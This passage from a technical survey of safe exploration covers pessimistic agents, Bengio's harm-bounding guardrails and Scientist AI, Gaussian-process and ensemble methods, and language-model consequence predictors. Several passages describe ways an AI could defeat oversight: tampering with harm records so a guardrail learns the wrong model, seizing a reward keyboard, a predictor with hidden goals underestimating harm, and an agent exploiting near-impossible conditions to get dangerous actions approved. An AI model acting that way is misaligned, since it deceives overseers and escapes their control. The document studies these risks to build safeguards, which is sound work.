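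Raising β has a price as well, because the agent then considers more models and finds fewer plans acceptable. The theorem makes no distinction between bad events and good ones. If nobody has ever cured a certain disease, an agent pessimistic enough to avoid unprecedented disasters may avoid the first cure as well. Its mentor has to go first. Once the mentor has caused E and the rewards continue, the agent can discard μ_E. (Cohen and Hutter assume that real rewards never fall below some positive minimum, so a reward of zero never occurs outside the agent's models.)

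The crossing example behaves differently because the trap model and the sound model predict different inspection results, so one good report is enough to discard the trap model. Suppose the designer moves a weight of 0.07 from the sound model to a third model, in which the bridge is a trap but inspections come out just as they would on a sound bridge. The sound model then has nine times the weight of the third model after any number of good reports, which limits it to at most 90% of the posterior. An agent with β = 0.95 therefore never crosses unless the mentor does so first.

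Computation is the other obstacle. Cohen and Hutter's agent is practical only for very simple lists of models, and they present it as an ideal for others to approximate.

### Putting a ceiling on the chance of harm

The pessimistic agent chooses its own actions, whereas Bengio and colleagues look for a guardrail, a separate check that blocks an action if its chance of harm could be above a limit C. They imagine a committee of experts whose theories all fit the data equally well. One member has the right theory, but nobody knows which. If that member is in the minority, a vote may underestimate the danger, but the highest estimate on the committee can't be lower than the true chance of harm. Since some theories are more plausible than others, the guardrail also needs a rule for when a theory is too implausible to consider.

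The first bound is for independent data, such as transitions drawn at random from many runs of a fixed policy. The guardrail multiplies each model's posterior weight by the chance of harm under that model, then uses the chance of harm under the model with the largest product.

| Model | Posterior weight | Chance of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.01 | 0.006 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
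| C | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |

Here the guardrail would use model B's estimate of 0.5, about twice the average of 0.246. If model C were the true one, 0.5 would still be too low. The theorem guarantees only that such underestimates stop once there is enough independent data. The true model then has the highest weight and keeps it, so another model can have the largest product only if it predicts at least as much harm. The theorem doesn't specify how much data is enough, and it doesn't cover an agent that changes its behaviour as it learns, because that agent's data are not independent.

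The bound for dependent data holds from the first step. The guardrail ranks the models by weight and keeps a model if its weight is at least α times the total weight of itself and all the models above it. It then takes the highest chance of harm among the models it has kept. Let i* be the true model. Bengio and colleagues proved that if

α < δP(i*)

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, this estimate is never below the true chance of harm, at any time or for any action. The proof follows from the martingale property. With probability at least 1 − δ, the weight of the true model never falls below δP(i*), which is more than α. Since the total of all the weights is 1, the true model always passes the test.

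Another version needs no such set. It takes the largest product of weight and harm, as with independent data, and divides it by δP(i*). With δ = 0.1 and P(i*) = 0.01, this multiplies the product by 1,000, so the result is often above 1 and therefore uninformative.

At the bridge, the trap model starts with a weight of 0.3, so a guardrail with α = 0.1 or α = 0.04 keeps it and blocks an immediate crossing. Inspecting is harmless in both models, so the guardrail allows it. If the inspection reports "sound", the trap model's weight falls to 0.045. A guardrail with α = 0.1 then drops the model and allows the crossing, but one with α = 0.04 keeps the model and still blocks it.

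If we put the guardrail with α = 0.1 around the Bayes-optimal agent, the agent inspects and follows the report, as it would without the guardrail. With α = 0.04, the agent still inspects, but the guardrail blocks it from crossing regardless of the report, and it ends up with 0.45, less than if it had stayed without inspecting.

The guarantee is weak for both settings. If the bridge is a trap, P(i*) is 0.3, so the guarantee holds only for δ above 1/3 with α = 0.1, and only for δ above 0.13 with α = 0.04. The actual error rates are lower, because a trap produces a false report only 10% of the time. The guardrail with α = 0.1 drops the true model whenever that happens, and the one with α = 0.04 never drops it.

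### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested these guardrails on the problem with ten actions and 1,024 equally likely models, which they call an exploding bandit. Each reward is the action's average plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. If a reward exceeds a threshold, the bandit explodes and the episode ends. Otherwise the episode ends after 25 steps, or earlier if the guardrail rejects all ten actions. They set the threshold at the expected average reward of the best action, to imitate cases where profit conflicts with safety. An action whose average equals the threshold causes an explosion half the time. The chance falls to 16% if the average is one point lower, and to about 2% if it is two points lower.

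The agent chose actions at random but favoured those with high expected rewards. Bengio and colleagues ran 10,000 episodes with each of four guardrails, at several values of the limit C.

| Guardrail | Estimate it compares with C | Result |
|---|---|---|
| True model | Chance of harm under the true model, which a real agent would not know | Almost no deaths when C is low, many when C is 0.1 |
| Average | Chance of harm averaged over the belief | No deaths when C is low, frequent deaths when it is higher, and generally less reward than with the true model |
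| Worst plausible model | Highest chance of harm among the models it keeps | With α near 0, few deaths and little reward; with α near 1, frequent deaths |
| Bound for independent data | Chance of harm under the model with the largest product | About as cautious as the worst plausible model with a low α |

Raising α let the agent take more risks and earn more reward, but with C = 0.1 and a high α, the reward began to fall because so many episodes ended early. With α near 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, even when C was higher.

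For middling values of α, the worst-plausible-model guardrail did about as well as the average. In some settings it had more deaths and less reward, and in others the opposite. The experiment gives little reason to prefer it, so the case for it depends on its guarantee. But with 1,024 equally likely models, P(i*) is about 0.001, and the guarantee does not hold for any α above that. At α = 0.1, the guardrail begins by keeping only ten of the 1,024 models, chosen arbitrarily because all the weights are equal, whereas a pessimistic agent with β = 0.95 would begin with 973.

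Bengio and colleagues also checked how often the highest estimate was at least as high as the true chance of harm. For larger values of α, this happened much more often than the theorem guarantees. However, the high overall rate came from the less dangerous actions. When the true chance of harm was 0.5, a large α usually gave an estimate that was too low.

### When the record of harm is wrong

The guardrail's data about harm come from some record of it, such as a sensor reading or a person's report. Two models can fit these data equally well even if one defines harm as what actually happens to people and the other defines it as whatever the record shows. Bengio and colleagues point out that the data cannot favour either model as long as the record is accurate. If somebody then tampers with the record so that it misses some harm, the new data fit the second model better, and the correct model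 loses weight.

Suppose the correct model has a weight of 0.2 and gives tampering a probability of harm of 1, while the other model has a weight of 0.8 and gives it a probability of 0. The weighted average is 0.2, so a guardrail that used the average with a limit of 0.25 would allow tampering. The worst plausible model gives 1, so if α is small enough for the guardrail to keep both models, the guardrail blocks the first act of tampering. The first act is the most important one to block because the evidence favours the wrong model afterwards.

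Cohen and Hutter discuss the same problem for rewards. Suppose that an operator rewards an agent by typing numbers on a keyboard. The agent may have one model in which its reward is the operator's satisfaction, and another in which its reward is whatever number someone types. An agent that maximises expected reward could benefit from seizing the keyboard once to test which model is right. A pessimistic agent that considers both models expects little reward from seizing the keyboard, because doing so would not satisfy the operator. Cohen and Hutter call this argument informal, and they advise readers to take its warning about the reward-maximising agent more seriously than its reassurance about the pessimistic one.

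### A guardrail around another AI

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, proposed building such an estimator on a much larger scale. Their "Scientist AI" would have a model of the world that generates theories to explain data, and a second component that answers questions by weighing those theories. It would have no goals of its own. One of its uses would be to check the actions of a separate AI agent in three steps:

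1. Work out the plausible interpretations of a safety rule written in ordinary language.
2. Estimate the probability that the agent's proposed action violates at least one of them.
3. Block the action if this probability is above a threshold.

The guardrail would also reject questions that assume something almost impossible. A conditional probability is undefined when its condition has probability zero and unreliable when the condition is extremely unlikely. A capable agent might exploit such conditions to get a dangerous action approved.

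The proposal would also separate choosing experiments from judging their risk. One component would suggest experiments that are likely to distinguish between competing theories, and the guardrail would screen out the dangerous ones before people ran any of them.

In the short term, Bengio and colleagues planned to adapt existing language models as guardrails. In the long term, they wanted to train a system from scratch to explain data, since a model that imitates people might also pick up human goals. They were unsure whether a guardrail could guarantee safety against a powerful agent that hides its aims. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* offers firm guarantees only as computing power grows without limit, and leaves misuse to security measures and the law. A user could turn the system into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and feeding the results back to it.

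Bengio launched a non-profit, LawZero, in June 2025 to build the system. He argued then that the guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. LawZero planned to demonstrate the method on open-source models first, then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for training at the scale of the leading systems.

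### The safety argument of 2026

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed argument for the design so far. They ask whether training could produce a predictor with hidden goals, which might deliberately underestimate harm. To make this unlikely, they set two main requirements. The training data must distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so that the predictor learns to explain what people write instead of imitating it. Training must also never reward a prediction for its effects on the world.

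The guardrail measures only the risk that an answer adds. It compares the odds of harm with and without the answer, and withholds the answer if the logarithm of the odds rises by more than a set amount. For example, if the chance of harm is 1% without the answer and 5% with it, the odds rise by a factor of 5.2 and their natural logarithm rises by 1.65.

These chances come from the predictor's approximation of a Bayesian posterior, which averages over theories. In this respect, the guardrail is closer to the bandit experiment's averaging guardrail than to its worst-plausible-model guardrail, although Bengio and colleagues recommend a safety margin for approximation errors.

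Their main theorem limits the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor:

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell

Bengio and colleagues group all possible predictors by their score on the training objective. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and C_bad is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R_shell were one in a million and C_bad were 100, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in 10,000. The researchers argue that R_shell is tiny because a serious plot would require the predictor to underestimate harm consistently across many questions. They expect C_bad to be small because training never rewards a predictor for the consequences of its answers.

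This argument covers less than an exploring agent needs. It does not cover harm from the predictor's unintentional errors, and it leaves open whether the posterior gives enough probability to the relevant dangers. If poor data lead the predictor to give the trap at the bridge too low a probability even once, the guardrail lets the agent cross, and the theorem does not cover the resulting harm. Bengio and colleagues also specify what the system for labelling the training data must do, but do not give a finished algorithm for it.

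LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, and proposes experiments to test them. In an interview recorded in April, Bengio told Wiblin (2026) that he believes the predictor can become a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. Wiblin reports critics' objections that the approach may be less sound in practice than on paper, and that it may arrive too late because the leading systems are advancing so fast and cost so much to match.

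LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (November 2026). Scientist AI will first act as a guardrail for other companies' models, such as Claude and Gemini, and block actions whose estimated chance of harm is above a threshold.

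## Gaussian-process and neural-network models of the environment

Most of the methods described so far use a list of models or a table of states. A car's position, direction and speed can take infinitely many values, so no table can hold them all, and the car is almost never in the same state twice. The agent therefore has to learn from similar states and actions, as Bıyık and colleagues' robots did. A Gaussian process expresses this similarity as a prior that the agent can update exactly. For larger problems, a group of neural networks can replace the Gaussian process.

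### A prior over functions

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. Suppose a rover wants to know how firm the ground is at every point s. Under a Gaussian process, the firmness at any one point has a normal distribution, and the values at several points have a joint normal distribution. The designer chooses the prior mean, often zero, and a kernel k(s, s′), which gives the covariance between the values at two points. A common choice is

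k(s, s′) = v × exp(−d²/2ℓ²)

where v is the prior variance, d is the distance between the points, and ℓ is a length scale that determines how far the agent generalises from each measurement.

After n measurements y with noise variance σ², the distribution at every point is still normal:

mean(s) = kₛᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ y

variance(s) = k(s, s) − kₛᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ kₛ

K is the matrix of covariances between the measured points, and kₛ is the vector of covariances between s and each of them. The variance does not depend on the measured values y, so the agent can work out how much a measurement would reduce its uncertainty before taking it.

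For example, suppose the rover sinks wherever the firmness is below 0. The prior has mean 0 and variance 1, and the length scale is 10 metres. The rover measures a firmness of 2 where it stands, with a noise standard deviation of 0.1.

| Distance from the measurement | Mean | Standard deviation | Mean minus two standard deviations | Chance of sinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 1.98 | 0.10 | 1.78 | almost 0 |
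| 5 m | 1.75 | 0.48 | 0.79 | 0.01% |
| 10 m | 1.20 | 0.80 | −0.39 | 7% |
| 30 m | 0.02 | 1.00 | −1.98 | 49% |

A confidence band runs from b standard deviations below the mean to b above it. The usual safety test accepts a point if the lower edge of the band is above the threshold. With b = 2, the test lets the rover drive 5 metres but not 10. This is equivalent to limiting the chance of harm at each point, under the belief, to 2.3%. If the rover drives 5 metres and measures again, it may be able to go further.

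### Expanding a safe area

SafeMDP, the algorithm in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, explores in this way. It knows where every move leads, and the moves have no randomness. What it does not know is a safety value for each state, which has to stay above a threshold. It starts from a small set of states that the designer knows to be safe, and repeats these steps:

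1. Compute the confidence band for every state.
2. Mark a state as safe if the lower edge of the band at some state already in the set is high enough to cover the distance between them. The safety value can change by at most L per unit of distance.
3. Add a marked state to the set only if the agent can reach it from the set in one move and can return through safe states.
4. Find the states in the set where a favourable measurement could show that further states are safe.
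5. Go to the most uncertain of these by the shortest safe path, measure there and update the belief.

The agent stops when no such state is left or when it knows all of them accurately enough. With probability at least 1 − δ, it never enters an unsafe state, and within a finite number of measurements it finds every state that it could safely reach and return from, up to a chosen accuracy. The proof requires limits on the noise, on L and on the safety function's norm under the kernel, which measures how irregular the function is. The designer has to know these limits in advance, and whether they hold depends on the choice of kernel.

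The researchers simulated a rover on a 120-by-70-metre area of Mars, divided into one-metre squares. The rover could climb slopes of 30 degrees, but they set the safety threshold at 25 degrees to be cautious. The prior over heights had a standard deviation of 10 metres and a length scale of 14.5 metres. Under the kernel, the height difference between neighbouring squares has a standard deviation of about 0.9 metres, compared with 14 metres if the heights were independent. An unmeasured step therefore has about a 30% chance of being too steep, which nearby measurements can reduce.

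In 525 rounds, SafeMDP explored over 80% of the area it could safely reach and avoided a crater the rover could not have left. An agent that ignored the return requirement got stuck. An agent that ignored the slope limit and one that moved at random each attempted an unsafe climb. Without step 4, the agent was safe but explored only a small part of the area.

These results come from a much narrower band than the theorem requires. The theorem sets

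b² = 2B + 300 γₜ log³(t/δ)

where B limits the norm of the safety function, and γₜ is the most information that t measurements could give about it. (It is not the discount factor.) Even if B were 0 and γₜ were only 1, the band at the 100th measurement would extend 363 standard deviations each way for δ = 0.05. Almost no new state would ever pass. The experiment used b² = 2, or about 1.4 standard deviations, which allows an 8% chance of harm at each point under the belief. The researchers also tuned the length scale to make the rover both safe and willing to explore.

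### When the agent does not know how it moves

SafeMDP's rover always knows where a move will take it. For a robot that does not, small errors can add up. Suppose that two nearby states can move apart by a factor of up to L at each step, and the model's prediction is off by up to e. After h steps, the total error can be as large as

e × (1 + L + L² + … + L^(h−1))

With L = 1.2 and an error of 1 centimetre per step, this is 26 centimetres after ten steps and almost 1.9 metres after twenty.

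In *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration*, Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2018) use a Gaussian process to model the dynamics, the function that gives the next state. They compute confidence intervals for whole trajectories without assuming that errors at different steps are independent. The robot may follow a plan only if the trajectories meet the safety constraints and end in a set of states known to be safe. This ensures that it always has a safe action available.

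Later methods often keep a set of plausible models, those whose predictions lie inside the confidence band everywhere. They use a pessimistic estimate of harm, so a plan has to be safe even in the worst plausible model. They then choose among the safe plans using an optimistic estimate of reward, or of how much the agent will learn, taken from the best plausible model.

Suppose that both models of the bridge are plausible and that the chance of ending up in the trap must not exceed 0.1 in either. Crossing at once exceeds this limit if the bridge is a trap, but inspecting and then following the report just meets it. In the sound model, inspecting first is worth more than staying, so the agent inspects. Cohen and Hutter's agent stays because it is also pessimistic about reward. With a limit of 0, the first agent would stay too, unless it got a bonus for learning.

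*Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) uses this combination for a robot that learns during one continuous run, without resets. Its algorithm, SageDynX, looks for a plan that is safe under every plausible model and ends in a known safe set. In at least one plausible model, the plan must also pass through a state where the dynamics are very uncertain.

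The robot may miss that state because it does not yet know how it moves, but it still learns something. If it ends up far from where the chosen model predicted, that model must have been inaccurate somewhere along the way, and the robot has collected data there. If it stays close to the prediction, it gets its measurement from the uncertain region.

After each update, SageDynX compares the highest reward possible under any plausible model with a reward it can guarantee. It stops exploring once the two are close enough, rather than trying to learn the dynamics everywhere. It always has a safe way back to the known safe set, but it can make a new plan without going back first.

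Prajapat and colleagues proved that, with high probability, the robot stays safe throughout and gets close to the best safe policy in finite time. That time can grow exponentially with the planning horizon if L is above 1. The proof assumes that the robot starts in a safe set where it can steer from any state to any other under every plausible model, and that it already has quite accurate estimates of the dynamics there. Noise limits how close the robot can get to the best safe policy.

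The tests of SageDynX used a simulated drone and racing car, with ten random seeds each. The drone had to trace a heart shape despite unknown aerodynamic effects. One comparison method never learned from new data, and another explored for the first 500 steps with the drone, or 1,000 with the car, before pursuing its task. SageDynX had about a tenth of the regret of either method. Planning one sequence of controls for the car took about 32 milliseconds, which is fast enough for real-time use.

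### Neural networks that disagree

An exact Gaussian process needs far more computation and memory as data accumulate, because the matrix K has a row and a column for every measurement. With two million measurements, it has four trillion entries. Standard kernels also work poorly on camera images, because a small movement can change thousands of pixels.

Researchers often use an ensemble of neural networks instead of a Gaussian process. They train several networks on the same data from different random starting points, and each network becomes a model of the environment. The networks tend to agree where data are plentiful and disagree where they are scarce, so researchers use the spread of the predictions as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty and treat the ensemble as a rough sample from the posterior. However, the spread may be smaller than the true error.

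*Safe Exploration Using Bayesian World Models and Log-Barrier Optimization* (As, Krause and Sukhija, 2024) presents an algorithm called CERL. The agent receives a cost signal as well as a reward, and the designer sets a budget for the expected total cost. CERL learns an ensemble of models from camera images, computes the policy's cost in each, and requires the highest cost to stay within the budget. It improves the policy in small steps and adds a penalty that grows without limit as the cost approaches the budget.

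CERL was tested on three tasks in Safety-Gym, a set of simulated navigation tasks with obstacles. Each episode lasted 1,000 steps and had a cost budget of 25. CERL stayed within the budget throughout training, while the other two algorithms tested, LAMBDA and CPO, took about 1.5 million steps (1,500 episodes) to get within it. LAMBDA's final performance was slightly better than CERL's on one task. CERL has no safety guarantee in practice, because its optimiser relies on assumptions that are hard to check.

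Taking the worst case over a few models can also miss a danger. If CERL's ensemble consisted of five independent draws from the belief at the bridge, there would be a 17% chance that none of them contained a trap. It would take nine draws to bring this below 5%. The members of a real ensemble are not independent draws, so the chance of missing a trap may be higher than this.

*ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) adds deliberate exploration to find out which other policies are safe, which CERL lacks. In the first stage, ActSafe ignores the task and chooses, among the policies it considers safe, the one expected to pass through the states where its predictions are most uncertain. The new data shrink the set of plausible models, so more policies pass the safety test. After a fixed number of episodes, ActSafe switches to maximising reward within the enlarged set of safe policies.

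When ActSafe models the environment with a Gaussian process, it provably stays within its safety limit while learning and finds a nearly optimal policy in a finite number of episodes. The designer must supply at least one safe policy to start from. For larger problems, including control from images, As and colleagues use neural networks and report far fewer violations of the safety limit than with earlier methods.

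The version with the proof expands its set of policies very cautiously. A new policy has to be close to one already in the set, and the bound on the difference in cost grows with the square of the episode length. For example, an episode might have 100 steps, a cost of at most 1 per step, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, and dynamics that change by at most one unit per unit of action. Changing every action by 0.001 then raises the bound by about 100, which is the largest possible cost of the whole episode.

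### Switching to a cautious policy

ActSafe's agent may do badly at its task for the whole first stage. SOOPER (Safe Online Optimism for Pessimistic Expansion in RL), an algorithm from *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026), has no separate exploration stage. It starts from a cautious policy that is safe but not very good at the task. The designer can train this policy in a simulator or on old data, with a penalty for uncertainty. SOOPER tries to learn a better policy and switches to the cautious one whenever the learned policy's next action might be too risky.

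Let C be the discounted cost so far in the episode, and d the budget. Let Q(s, a) be a pessimistic estimate of the future cost if the agent takes action a now and then follows the cautious policy. The agent takes the learned policy's action at step t only if

C + γᵗ Q(s, a) < d

Otherwise, the cautious policy chooses the action. Suppose the budget is 5, the discount factor is 0.99, and the agent has accumulated a cost of 2 after ten steps. If Q is 3, the total is 2 + 0.904 × 3 = 4.7, and the agent takes the action. If Q is 3.5, the total is 5.2, and the cautious policy takes over. The rule works because the agent approves an action only if it could hand over to the cautious policy immediately after it and still expect to stay within the budget.

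SOOPER predicts the cost with its average model and adds a penalty of λ times the model's uncertainty at each step, because finding the worst plausible model every time would take too long. Wendl and colleagues proved that a large enough λ makes this estimate at least as high as the cost in the worst plausible model. With probability at least 1 − δ, the expected cost then stays within the budget in every episode.

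The λ in the proof is very large. With a maximum cost of 1 per step, a discount factor of 0.99, four state variables, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 and a band of two standard deviations, it is 5,940. An uncertainty of 0.001 at every step would then add 594 to the estimated cost, although the real discounted cost cannot exceed 100. In the experiments, λ was a tunable setting. On a task in which a cart must swing up a pole, a larger λ kept the agent within the budget more reliably but reduced its reward.

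The guarantee treats wrong models and bad luck differently. Suppose a trap causes 1 unit of harm at every step forever, for a discounted total of 100. A harm budget of 5 lets the agent follow a policy that has a 5% chance of entering the trap at the first step, even when it knows the dynamics perfectly. But if the agent doesn't know whether an action always leads to the trap, it has to assume that it does.

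SOOPER trains its policy in simulation, using the learned model. Whenever the switching rule would switch to the cautious policy, the simulated episode ends, and the agent receives a low estimate of the reward the cautious policy would have earned from there. The agent therefore learns to avoid the switch if it can safely earn more. It also gets a bonus for visiting uncertain states, because the best safe policy may be one it cannot yet show to be safe.

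Wendl and colleagues proved that the total regret over N episodes grows no faster than

Γ^(7/2) × √N

where Γ measures how much there is to learn about the dynamics from roughly that many episodes. For smooth dynamics, Γ grows slowly and the regret per episode shrinks towards zero. If Γ grew like a power of N above 1/7, the bound would no longer show that the agent improves. The proof also assumes Gaussian noise, known limits on how fast the dynamics and costs can change, and a cautious policy whose future cost is never higher than that of the best safe policy, from any state.

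### SOOPER in simulation and on a real car

Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER with an ensemble of neural networks in place of the Gaussian process. They trained each cautious policy in one simulator and continued learning in another with different physics, such as a longer pole or weaker motors. SOOPER stayed within the safety limit throughout training on all five tasks. Its final reward matched or exceeded that of every other method that stayed within the limit. SOOPER also stayed within the limit when it controlled the cart and pole from 64-by-64-pixel images, and when its cautious policy was trained on two million recorded steps of a navigation task.

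Other tests removed one part at a time. When simulated episodes no longer ended at a switch to the cautious policy, the agent had no signal that it was relying on that policy, and its costs remained high on two tasks. Another test halved the size of the goal in a navigation task. SOOPER learned the task from a policy trained on the larger goal, but agents that learned from scratch did not learn it within 200 episodes, whether their fallback was that policy or braking. A good cautious policy therefore makes learning faster as well as safer.

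The hardware test used a remote-controlled racing car that received commands 60 times a second and had to reach a goal behind three tyres. The cost assigned to a collision increased with speed. The cautious policy came from a simple physics simulator. Across five random seeds, SOOPER ended with about twice the reward of the cautious policy, and its average cost stayed within the budget throughout. A second version did well with a cautious policy trained on 25,000 recorded steps from the real car.

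This is good evidence that the method can work outside a simulator, but it comes from one small car on one course. The budget applies to average cost, so the results do not rule out an occasional bad run. Wendl and colleagues say that limiting the probability of entering particular states and learning without resets between episodes remain open problems. SageDynX already learns without resets, but it needs a Gaussian process or another model with similar error bounds.

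### Language models that predict consequences

Software agents work with files, web pages and messages. Choosing a Gaussian-process kernel for such an environment would be hard, but a language model already encodes some information about what usually happens after a command or a click. Several systems built in 2026 use a language model to predict the effects of an agent's action before the agent takes it.

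In *SafePred*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) give the example of an agent that changes a computer's main version of Python to get a project running. The change fixes the immediate problem but breaks other programs that depend on the old version, and recovery may require reinstalling the system.

The guardrail gives a language model the current screen, the task, the proposed action and a set of safety rules. The model describes the action's immediate and likely long-term effects and lists any rules the action would break. A fixed formula turns this list into a risk score. If the score is above a threshold, the agent receives an explanation and has to propose a different action.

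The test used an agent based on GPT-4o and a predictor based on Qwen3-Max. On OS-Harm, a set of computer tasks, the share of tasks in which the agent followed the rules rose from 87% to 99%. On WASP, where web pages contain hidden instructions from an attacker, it rose from 54.8% to 97.6%. The agent also completed more tasks, rising from 22% to 35% on OS-Harm and from 63.1% to 97.6% on WASP.

Most of this improvement came from tasks with immediate risks. On the OS-Harm tasks with long-term risks, the agent already followed the rules 93.2% of the time without a guardrail, and the guardrail raised this to 100%. The percentages correspond to 44 tasks, so the difference is three. That is little evidence about whether the system prevents delayed harm, which it was designed to do.

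*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, November 2026) reports mixed results from a broader test. It compared four agents with and without a predictive guardrail, which checks proposed actions and blocks the risky ones. Each agent's own language model made the predictions. The agents worked on office tasks, scored from 0 to 100 for safety and completion, and on simulated household tasks. Each cell gives the result without the guardrail, then with it.

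| Agent's model | Office tasks: safety | Office tasks: completion | Household tasks completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8, 85.1 | 83.6, 82.4 | 23.0%, 22.4% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5, 72.2 | 88.1, 88.2 | 20.4%, 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4, 74.5 | 85.7, 77.3 | 28.3%, 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5, 78.3 | 89.8, 85.2 | 27.5%, 26.0% |

The guardrail made all four agents safer on the office tasks, but on the household tasks only Gemini improved. The guardrail also increased token use to 6.3 times the original amount on the office tasks and 3.2 times on the household tasks. When the agents could choose whether to ask for a prediction and whether to follow it, safety scores on the office tasks rose for two agents and fell for the other two.

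Zhao and colleagues also tested seven language models as predictors on recorded runs. Several had good overall accuracy but missed many of the risky actions. Most actions are harmless, so a predictor can score well by labeling nearly all of them safe. The models' ability to detect risks often dropped sharply when they had to look more than one action ahead.

Better predictions might not be enough to make an agent safer. Instead of predictions, the researchers gave the Qwen agent the results of running each action in a separate copy of the environment. Its safety score was 84.7, about the same as the 85.1 it got with ordinary predictions. When they inverted the predictions, the safety score rose to 90.1, but task completion fell to 13.7. An agent that gets almost nothing done has few chances to break a rule, so a higher safety score does not show that the predictions were good.

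Neither system represents a belief over models. SafePred produces one description of the future, and its threshold applies to the severity of the predicted violations, not their probability. The predictor in Zhao and colleagues' study returns one verdict, along with the rules it expects the action to break and a reason. In the bridge example, a predictor that reported only the most probable outcome would predict that the bridge is sound and let the agent cross despite the 30% chance of a trap, giving it no reason to inspect the bridge first.

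## What goes wrong when the prior is wrong

Every calculation so far has assumed that the bridge's 0.3 chance of being a trap is correct. Suppose instead that the designer guessed this number. The agent plans with the guess, but its results across many similar bridges depend on the share that are actually traps.

### Too confident or too fearful

With a trap probability of 0.05, the agent expects a return of 0.95 from crossing and at most 0.855 from inspecting first, so it crosses at once. With a trap probability of 0.80, it expects 0.20 from crossing, 0.495 from inspecting and 0.50 from staying, so it stays forever. Each cell of the table gives the average return and, in brackets, the chance of ending up in a trap.

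| Agent's trap probability | What it does | If 5% of bridges are traps | If 30% are traps | If 90% are traps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Crosses at once | 0.95 (5%) | 0.70 (30%) | 0.10 (90%) |
| 0.30 | Inspects, then follows the report | 0.83 (0.5%) | 0.72 (3%) | 0.45 (9%) |
| 0.80 | Stays | 0.50 (0%) | 0.50 (0%) | 0.50 (0%) |

Even a free inspection would not help the confident agent. A report of "trap" raises the agent's probability of a trap only from 0.05 to 0.32, so crossing still looks better than staying. A second such report would make staying look better, but the agent can inspect only once.

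A single report of "sound" would lower the fearful agent's trap probability from 0.80 to 0.31, which is enough to change its decision. It never gets the report, because it estimates that inspecting is worth 0.005 less than staying. If the bridge is sound, the agent therefore gets only half the reward it could have had.

Neither mistake shows up in the agent's record in time to correct it, because the confident agent has no bad results until it is in the trap, and the fearful agent collects the 0.5 it expected at every step.

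### The dogmatic prior

A prior can also make an agent expect harm from every way of behaving except one. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved that for any computable policy, however poor, there is a prior that makes AIXI follow it as long as it still yields tolerable reward. Such a prior gives some weight to every computable environment, including the true one.

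The proof starts from an ordinary prior of this kind. Let ξ be its averaged prediction, and let π be the policy that the agent is to follow. Leike and Hutter construct an environment ν that behaves exactly as ξ predicts while the agent follows π, but gives zero reward forever once the agent does anything else. The new prior gives a weight of 1/2 to ν and ε/2 to ξ, where ε is a small number. With values between 0 and 1, the argument has three steps:

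1. While the agent follows π, ν and ξ predict the same observations, so no data can change their relative weights. The posterior stays at 1/(1 + ε) for ν and ε/(1 + ε) for ξ.
2. Deviating from π is worth nothing under ν and at most 1 under ξ. Its expected value is therefore at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε.
3. Following π is worth the same under both. As long as the agent expects more than ε from π, it follows π.

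With ε = 0.1, ν holds 91% of the posterior. The agent then sticks to any policy from which it expects a return above 0.1, even if another policy would return 1. Data cannot distinguish two environments that differ only after an event that has never happened, which is also why Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent avoids unprecedented disasters.

Leike and Hutter chose their prior to make the agent fail, but a much less extreme prior also causes failure in the bridge example. Suppose the designer adds a model in which even inspecting leads to the trap, gives it a weight of 0.31, and divides the other 0.69 between the sound and trap models in the same proportion as before. Inspecting is now worth 0.69 × 0.72 = 0.497, which is less than staying, so the agent stays forever. If the bridge is sound, the true model has had a weight of 0.48 from the start, but the agent still never acts on it.

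Leike and Hutter also describe an indifference prior for an agent that cares about only a fixed number of steps. Under this prior, an unknown random code scrambles the agent's actions throughout those steps, so every action looks equally good and the agent's behaviour depends only on how it breaks ties. They call this construction unnatural because it has to change whenever the agent's lifetime gets longer.

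A poor choice of universal prior adds only a limited number of errors in pure prediction, but it can bias an agent that acts forever. Leike and Hutter suggest extra exploration or optimism as a remedy. In environments with traps, however, both bring back the danger the prior was supposed to prevent.

### When no model on the list is true

The agent's list of models may also leave out the true environment. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls the assumption that the true environment has nonzero prior probability "realizability". It argues that AIXI can serve as a standard of rationality only because it is much bigger than the environment it learns about. A real agent is smaller than its environment, so all its models are simplifications.

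Esponda and Pouzo (2015), in *Equilibrium in Misspecified Markov Decision Processes*, worked out where the posterior goes in that case. Let f(s, a) be the share of time that the agent spends taking action a in state s, and let P* be the true transition probability. If these shares settle down, the posterior concentrates on the models m with the smallest value of

Σₛ,ₐ f(s, a) × Σₛ′ P*(s′ | s, a) × ln[P*(s′ | s, a) / P(s′ | s, a, m)]

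The inner sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how badly one distribution predicts outcomes drawn from another. An action the agent never takes has f = 0 and adds nothing to the total, so the winning model can be completely wrong about that action.

Sometimes the posterior never converges. For example, if a coin is fair but the agent's only models give heads a probability of 1/4 or 3/4, both are equally far from the truth, and the posterior keeps swinging between them.

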